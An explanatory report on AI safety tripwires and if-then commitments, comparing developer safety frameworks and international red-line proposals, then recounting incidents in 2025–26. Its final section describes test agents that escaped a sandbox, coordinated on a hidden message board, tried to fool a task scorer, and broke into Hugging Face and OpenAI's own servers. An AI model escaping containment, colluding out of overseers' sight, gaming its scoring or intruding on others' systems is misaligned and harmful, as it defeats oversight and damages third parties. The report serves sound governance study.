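# Agreed tripwires for emergency action in AI incidents, and acting alone when shared bodies do nothing

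## What is a tripwire, and what must it specify?

In AI governance, a tripwire is a condition that people agree, before anything goes wrong, should trigger a stated response. For example, a company might decide in January to switch off any model that copies itself to an outside computer. If a model does so in June, the company can act without debating what to do. A promise to take a stated measure if a tripwire condition occurs is called an if-then commitment. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, publish these commitments in documents they call safety frameworks. A red line is the strictest kind of tripwire. It marks something that must not happen at all, whereas other tripwires call for more safeguards.

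Intervention means any step that stops, restricts or disables an AI system or project, from pausing a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to attacking a data centre. People can also intervene without a tripwire, by judging the situation at the time, which is called ad hoc action. Sometimes the decision belongs to a shared body, a forum whose members must decide together, such as the UN Security Council, a treaty committee or an industry group. Unilateral action is intervention by a developer or state without such a body's decision.

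An AI incident is an event in which a system causes harm, nearly causes it, or acts outside the authority its operator gave it. Most incidents leave time for an investigation. In an emergency, the harm is spreading or will soon be irreversible, and somebody has to intervene before the facts are complete. A chatbot revealing customers' records is an incident. An AI agent (a system that takes actions on computers by itself) breaking into one hospital network after another is an emergency, and if its developer cannot reliably stop it, the emergency is also a loss of control. An incident can become an emergency within hours, so somebody has to judge which of the two is under way.

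The two recurring questions in this subject are whether conditions agreed in advance work better than judgement during an incident, and who may act if the shared body that should decide does nothing. Having a tripwire does not by itself settle the second question, because a tripwire that leaves the decision to a committee is of little use if the committee never meets.

### An early scheme: the model as expert adviser

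Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, worked through one example in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Only a handful of organisations had published such commitments by then, and Karnofsky described the work as "experimenting and prototyping". Developers have since rewritten their frameworks, but the primer still explains clearly how the parts of a commitment fit together.

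Karnofsky's example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and fewer still would want to. He worried that a model could become good enough to substitute for a human expert, because everyone with access to it could then get expert advice on making such a weapon.

The scheme first specifies a model capability. Karnofsky imagined a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

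A tripwire must also specify a test for the capability. The ideal experiment would give the model to one group of such people, give another group only textbooks and search engines, tell both to build and release the weapon, and compare the results. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky listed easier substitutes. Volunteers can attempt comparable laboratory work with a harmless stand-in. A human expert can play the part of a future model over a chat channel, which shows where advice helps most. The easiest substitute, and the usual method in 2024, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, but doing well doesn't establish that it would be one.

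Karnofsky addressed this gap three months later in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes, no harder test is available to rule out the dangerous capability, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

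Tests can also understate a model's ability, if the testers prompt it badly, or overstate it, if the model has memorised similar problems. Developers can allow for the first error with a buffer, by responding when the capability seems near, before it is plainly present. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic's first policy planned tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power behind a model adjusted for better methods. The company set the alarm at a point where effective compute would have to grow another sixfold to reach the level of real concern. A model just under the alarm could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still fall short of that level, with some room left for the time that testing takes.

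If the tests find the capability, the developer must have two safeguards. It may offer the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. The first safeguard does little without the second, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A "red team" of testers checks the first safeguard by attacking it, and certifies it only if the attacks fail.

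If the developer cannot provide these safeguards, it should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing further development at the first warning signs. A developer that waits until the model is finished will already be storing a model it cannot keep safe.

He also allowed for an "escape clause" that would release the developer from a commitment if a rival outside the scheme came close to building a more capable model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had suggested stricter wording, under which the developer would first exhaust other ways of reducing the risk and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

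All this is burdensome, so Karnofsky reserved it for a few dangers. In the second paper he asked for a plausible route to harm, safeguards that are hard to put in place (a developer can adopt easy ones at once, without a commitment), and very high stakes, meaning a nontrivial likelihood of damage above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The capability should also be one that might arrive fairly soon, and its description should be good enough to design a limit eval from. Six candidates at least plausibly met these criteria. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the others are cheap mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. The damage estimates behind the list were informal, and Karnofsky said the case for the cyber tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others. He also disclosed that he is married to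 the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Six things to specify

Karnofsky focused mainly on where to set the tripwires and what should happen when a model crosses one. He set enforcement and accountability aside in the second paper. This approach may be enough at first within a single company, because the chief executive can decide whatever the text leaves open. When several companies or governments have to act together, nobody has that power.

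A complete tripwire must specify six things: the condition, who observes it, who declares that it has occurred, what must then happen, by when, and what happens if nobody decides (the default rule).

In an invented agreement among four countries, the tripwire is crossed when a model runs on a computer where its developer did not put it. Computer owners must look for such copies and report them to a duty officer at a national AI safety institute. The officer has four hours to declare whether the tripwire has been crossed. If she declares that it has, then within two more hours the developer must suspend the model everywhere and the owners must disconnect the copies. If she has declared nothing after four hours, the same duties begin anyway and last until she rules. One Saturday night, a copy turns up at a hosting company abroad. The table shows what happens if the drafters left out one of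 the six elements.

| Missing element | What goes wrong on Saturday night |
|---|---|
| The condition | The agreement covers only "dangerous autonomous behaviour". The developer calls the copy a backup, the hosting company calls it a break-in, and the officer has no test by which to choose. |
| The observer | Nobody has the job of looking. A technician deletes the copy as ordinary malware, and the others keep running. |
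| The declarer | The developer waits for the institute, the institute waits for the ministry, and the ministry waits for the developer. |
| The response | The officer declares the tripwire crossed. The developer posts a warning on its website and claims to have kept its promise. |
| The deadline | The developer agrees to suspend the model and puts the matter on the agenda for Thursday's board meeting. |
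| The default rule | The officer is on a long flight. Without her declaration nobody has a duty to do anything, and the model keeps running. |

Observing and declaring are separate jobs because the people who see a problem first often work for the company that would lose money from a shutdown. An outside official has less to lose, but she can only rule on what the insiders tell her. An agreement without a default rule favours continued operation, because a running AI system keeps running until someone decides to stop it. A rule that stops the system after four hours without a decision reverses this, but it also causes some shutdowns over false alarms.

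### What a model could do, and what a system has done

The invented agreement is an event tripwire, triggered by something a system has done, whereas Karnofsky's example is a capability tripwire, triggered by something a model could do. This difference affects nearly every element in the table.

Evidence of a capability comes from tests. A developer can run them before release, while there is still time to prepare safeguards, but the result is always an inference. The Carnegie Endowment primer says testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Evidence of an event comes from computer logs, victims and outside investigators. It shows what has happened, so less has to be inferred about what the system can do. But it comes late, possibly after the damage, and the people responsible for responding may have hours instead of the months a capability test would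 have given them. The dispute is then about what the event was, such as whether the developer had authorised the action or whether the system was still inside a test.

Karnofsky designed his scheme for prevention. He thought that risks that build up through many smaller incidents might be better handled by noticing and reacting to them, which is close to ad hoc action. But the kind of emergency described above is an event, and a list of capability tripwires contains no instructions for the people who must respond to it, beyond whatever safeguards are already in place.

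### The calls for agreed red lines

Companies can set their own tripwires, but the demand that governments agree on some together owes much to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton attended its Beijing meeting in March 2024, according to the hosts' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The meeting's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. The first rules out any system that can replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree to this and take part in it. No system should take actions to increase its power unduly, give substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by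 itself. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The wording mixes tripwires based on capability with tripwires based on behavior. The scientists wrote "able to" in the first tripwire, so a model that can copy itself triggers it even if it never has. The second applies only to models that "take actions" to grab power, so the ability alone does not trigger it.

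Some of the lines are also much easier to test than others. To address this, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' views and not the OECD's, recommends drawing one boundary around what is clearly acceptable and another around what is clearly not, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. This method suits copying, which is an identifiable act, but is harder to apply to power-seeking. The essay tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which would seem to include an assistant renting extra computing power because its user asked it to.

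At a later meeting in Venice, the scientists moved from red lines to procedures. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asked national AI safety authorities to commit to "incident reporting, tripwires, and contingency plans". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reported that an international body would ensure that states adopted these measures.

A wider campaign followed in September 2025, when the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the United Nations. Its signatories, now more than 300 prominent people, urge governments to reach an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". A prohibition on a use, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons,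 binds people, while one on a behaviour, such as replicating without authorisation, binds the system's design. The campaign doesn't endorse specific red lines and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them. For enforcement, it suggests a treaty, national regulators and an international body that verifies compliance. These proposals cover the observer and part of the response, but include no time limit for acting on a breach and no default rule.

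National leaders have since come closer to the language of tripwires. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cited recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities. It asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*). This leaves out most of what a tripwire must specify. The response is a meeting, and the leaders did not say what the thresholds are, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out. The trigger is also a capability, although the cases that worried the leaders were events. The newspaper counted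 22 leaders behind the call, none of them from the United States, China, Britain or France.

On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A framework finished at that deadline would come almost a year later than the Global Call's signatories had hoped. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) allows for such delay by proposing that governments should draft treaty texts now, with red lines in them, and adopt them quickly when a crisis comes. The conditions would be ready in advance, but governments would still have to agree to be bound by them during the emergency.

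## What have developers promised to do, and what lets them out?

Governments have yet to agree on tripwires, but in May 2024 sixteen developers promised to set their own. The developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework defining what level of risk would be intolerable and explaining how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds it had set.

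That promise is strict as written, because it covers training as well as release. But each company set its own thresholds and would judge for itself whether it had crossed them.

In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter (2025), saw two advantages in such promises. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still accept them, because a promise about a dangerous capability requires nothing if the capability never arrives. The promises also give managers a commercial reason to budget for hiring security and safety staff, because missing safeguards can delay the next model. This second advantage depends on managers believing that the company really would stop.

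### The frameworks side by side

Developers revise their frameworks often, so the table gives a date for each one. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years. Google DeepMind's row mentions a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

| Developer and version | Tripwires | Measure | Who declares a crossing | What the measure covers |
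|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon; help with novel ones; "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings"; "automated R&D in key domains" | Safeguards against misuse and theft, monitoring, published risk reports; a duty to delay in two competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Release and internal use; development only where the duty to delay applies |
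| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Release at High; development as well at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | A safety case and tighter security for the weights | Internal governance councils | Release, and large-scale internal use at the AI research levels |
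| Meta, February 2025 | "High" or "critical" risk in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology | No release at high; a halt to development at critical | Senior managers | Release at high; development at critical |
| xAI, August 2025 | Test scores for answering dangerous questions and for dishonesty | Safeguards that keep the scores within limits | Staff responsible for each risk | Mainly release |

The same danger can be a tripwire at one company and absent from another's list. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's table of thresholds does not include them. Anthropic also has no threshold for a model that can copy itself and survive on its own, although copying comes first among the red lines that the IDAIS scientists drew up in Beijing. Anthropic's first policy included such a threshold, but in October 2024 the company turned it into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing,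 because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for stronger safeguards.

xAI's limits are the easiest to check, because they are numbers. In its 2025 framework, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about weapons and to be dishonest less than half the time on a standard test. These figures measure how a model behaves under test and reveal little about how much harm its answers could do. xAI also wrote that it would temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running made a catastrophe materially more likely, which comes closer to an event tripwire than most of the thresholds in the table.

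OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level is a capability tripwire. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model meets the threshold if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, the company declared that a model called Astra had met the threshold, the first model to do so.

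By then OpenAI had decided that the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted its systems. It announced a rewrite in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported a new rule that took effect before the rewrite. OpenAI must monitor its most capable models throughout reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns from rewards. The monitors should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and they add roughly 20 percent to the computing cost.

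OpenAI described further checks in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access. These rules cover training and internal use more fully than the 2025 framework did. They are less firm about who checks the company's conclusions, since the Safety Advisory Group "may" review them and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them.

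### How Anthropic defines a crossing

Anthropic's first threshold resembles Karnofsky's example of the model as expert adviser. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, with a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky suggested a budget, a period and a probability of success, but Anthropic gives none of these. Its planned safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, attacks by testers, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and protection of the model's weights.

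The second threshold concerns novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic plans to do less at this threshold than it recommends for the industry. It recommends that developers protect their weights roughly to SL4, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND and meant to hold off state-backed hackers. Its own plan is to extend the first threshold's safeguards to more kinds of use and to share the most worrying routes to such a weapon with policymakers.

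The threshold for automated research has the most exact definition. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from AI doing the research.

Dramatic acceleration means double the normal rate, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress. Progress in AI multiplies, so doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. If developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold. The normal rate must be one that developers reached without much help from AI, and the comparison must include the fastest progress they sustained over at least three generations of models.

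Anthropic's threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI. In July 2026, after the question came up in internal discussion, the company decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because the two effects could go on cancelling out. Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

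The definition also leaves much to the company's judgement, because it covers acceleration that Anthropic only expects as well as acceleration it observes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company told the US securities regulator it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had reported that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but an outsider could not have predicted from the definition when the company would declare a crossing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Only Anthropic could declare a crossing, although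 METR could publish its disagreement.

### What happens if a competitor promises less

A developer that stops while its rivals carry on may lose business without making anyone safer. Karnofsky's escape clause and METR's stricter version of it were meant to address this problem. Painter said METR's version applies when a developer concludes that the risk from AI is already intolerable and that stopping would make it worse. The developer would then have to warn the authorities and its own staff, argue for state intervention, and tell the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical. Painter noticed more questions about this situation after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how close its models were to the frontier. He thought companies still had to work out what the duties meant, such as what would count as arguing for state intervention.

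OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions rule out quietly matching the least careful competitor. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and if several companies have similar clauses, each can lower its safeguards a little after another does.

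Google DeepMind's clause is looser. The company presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta built the comparison with rivals into its tripwire. In its 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model that gave the same help as a rival's might therefore never reach that level, and Meta's promise would not apply.

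Anthropic's older policy also had an exception, which let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them (Mengesha 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Anthropic would then have acknowledged the overall level of risk and pressed the US government to regulate. This was close to METR's proposal, and the basic promise to pause still applied in every other situation.

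### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, says Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still opened by citing "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

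The company had already loosened some of the details behind this promise, and each change gave it more room for judgement. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed sixfold buffer described in the previous section, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine the right size. It also stopped naming its tests in advance and instead asked staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for the next level before building models at the current one. There were reasons for these changes, since preset tests can miss new dangers and a three-month testing schedule had left staff little time to improve their methods.

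Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter demands are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Separately, it said it had made its requirements less specific because nobody could yet say in detail which tests or safeguards future models would need.

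Two duties to delay remain, and both apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
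- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic may have no duty to delay in a race where it is level with two competitors. The first duty does not apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second does not apply if either competitor lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic was worried about this kind of race when it rewrote the policy. It can still choose to delay, and the policy has been clearer about this since April 2026. Late that year, it chose to postpone training its next model, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

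Anthropic's new policy makes it harder to use competitors as an excuse in private. If Anthropic judges that the industry is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by how little its own models add to that risk, its public risk report must compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve. Anthropic must therefore disclose more of the reasoning behind its decision than it would under OpenAI's clause, which calls for a public acknowledgement.

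Critics were not persuaded that this made up for the lost promise. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of doubts about Anthropic. He objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He added that a second document, which the company wrote to supplement the policy, contains no binding rules on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses Calvin's list and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

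Amodei answered by listing costly decisions, such as strictly filtering biological questions and delaying a model called Mythos. thezvi agreed that the costs were substantial. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety before revenue. But Calvin's complaint was about what the company has bound itself to do, and the text supports him there, because both remaining duties to delay depend on where its rivals stand.

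### What the frameworks leave out about other developers

Competitor clauses treat other companies only as rivals. Mengesha examined how the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would help several organisations respond together after prevention had failed. He found their tripwires "internally focused and siloed by hazard category". When a tripwire is crossed, the company is supposed to strengthen its own safeguards against one type of danger, but the tripwire doesn't specify what other developers, cloud providers or the authorities will do.

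Mengesha gave examples that fall between the categories. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biological laboratory. A model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself, so that nobody knows how dangerous it is. He argues that in such cases the people in charge would either be having the important conversations for the first time or making decisions without knowing how the others were reasoning.

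Mengesha's explanation is partly economic. The company pays for preparation, while the benefit is spread across society. A precise public plan also takes away discretion that managers might want later. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, he argues, citing experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

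Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and run exercises. Companies might put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act on their own tripwire. He accepts that some would file impressive plans that they had neither the means nor the intention to carry out.

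Mengesha argues from examples and did not code the policies systematically. He says the frameworks contain "firm pre-commitments" to halt or withhold deployment, but this has not been true of Anthropic's policy since February 2026. His references include no framework from Google DeepMind. Still, Anthropic's current text supports his main finding. Its section on competitors covers only Anthropic's own pace and precautions. It has no procedure for warning another developer about an escaped model, or for asking a cloud provider to disconnect one.

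Developers have begun to ask for common tripwires. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, the first of them based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause that September as a reason for shared standards. These standards would set out when every developer should hold back, but not how developers should respond together to an accident.

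### Which of the six elements are missing

All five frameworks state conditions, but most do not settle how to test whether those conditions have been met. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about the evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The people who check are mostly the developer's own staff. Anthropic has to bring in an outside reviewer only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a risk report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

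The frameworks are fairly clear about who declares that a threshold has been crossed, and it is always someone inside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough. Deciding internally is quick, but the people who decide work for a company that would lose money by stopping.

The usual response is to add safeguards before the next step in a model's development. If an engineer discovers that a model is already attacking someone else's computers, most of the frameworks do not specify whether she should shut it down or who can authorise her to.

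Deadlines are the element most often missing from developers' commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI set time limits for reporting or detecting problems, but neither sets one for deciding what to do next. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. OpenAI's monitors have 30 minutes to raise an alarm.

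Default rules are also rare, although the early promises contained a simple one. Under the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's old policy, a developer without adequate safeguards had to stop, so a model stayed on hold while its safety was in dispute. OpenAI and Meta kept this rule for their highest thresholds, though OpenAI's competitor clause and Meta's narrow definition of "critical" limit it. Anthropic now keeps the rule only while it has a clear lead or all its close competitors are careful too. None of the five has a rule that shuts down a running system that has begun to do damage if the people in charge fail to decide in time.

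## Did the written conditions govern what developers did in 2025 and 2026?

Events have tested these promises several times since May 2025. Twice, a developer announced that a new model might have crossed one of its capability thresholds. On other occasions, a system did something nobody had authorised, and the developer had to decide what to stop and for how long. In each case, the questions are whether a written condition existed, whether events met it, whether the company responded as it had written, and how long that took. Most of the answers come from the companies, which choose what to publish.

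### Two models near a threshold

In 2025 Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter protection at each level. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May, it applied the third level, ASL-3, for the first time. The threshold for ASL-3 concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, as it had with earlier models. As a precaution, it added filters against dangerous requests and tightened security for the model's weights.

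Anthropic's policy called for this, because it told the company to treat a threshold as crossed if staff could not show that a model was far enough from it. Anthropic had the safeguards ready on the day of release. This was a fairly mild test of the policy, because the company could follow it without stopping anything.

OpenAI faced a similar doubt on the night of 6 August 2026. After several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can reach this level by exploiting unknown flaws, as described earlier, or, given only a general goal, by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected systems.

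OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model rated Critical, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI applied this rule to Astra before it was sure the model was Critical. It paused internal work that did not yet meet stricter security rules and monitored every use of the model as an agent. The framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

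OpenAI took another 25 days to settle the rating. Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold.

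When OpenAI released Astra, it reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. It also warned users that the safeguards might block legitimate work by mistake, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Astra met a condition OpenAI had written down, and OpenAI responded roughly as it had said it would. The restrictions began while the rating was still in doubt, so the model was not left unprotected during the 25 days of testing. But under the framework, safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI alone decided what was sufficient. In tests that used tricks for getting round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model itself, and OpenAI relied on separate filters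 and monitoring to deal with those.

It is also hard to tell how much of OpenAI's caution came from the framework, because eighteen days before the Astra announcement, OpenAI had discovered that its own agents had hacked another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models for hacking. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. The agents could still install software from an internal store called Artifactory, which was connected to the internet.

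In its technical report, OpenAI traced the trouble back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. More agents found such notes and added their own, until agents that were supposed to be working separately were using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at around that time.

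On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the alarm to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' traffic then overloaded Artifactory, which crashed late on 4 July. While investigating the crash, staff found an unauthorised administrator account. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system, accidentally erasing the message board. The managers overseeing this response did not realise the board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

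Within about a day, agents were on the internet again and had started a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

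Many of the agents had impossible tasks. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym, which says that a correct flag counts only if the agent obtained it in the intended way. They began looking for a way to fool the scorer.

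Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find clues. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July agents extracted secrets from the company's servers, then began running their own commands there. About 700 agents were taking part by that afternoon. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

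Some agents refused to join and called the hacking unethical in their recorded reasoning. One agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and waited, but went ahead after another posted "GO" on the board. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

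Activity on the board fell sharply towards the end of 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face detected the intruders and contained them by itself, then disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected.

OpenAI found out because agents were also attacking its own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took full control of one of OpenAI's servers. On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had stolen the same ones. OpenAI told the public the following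 day.

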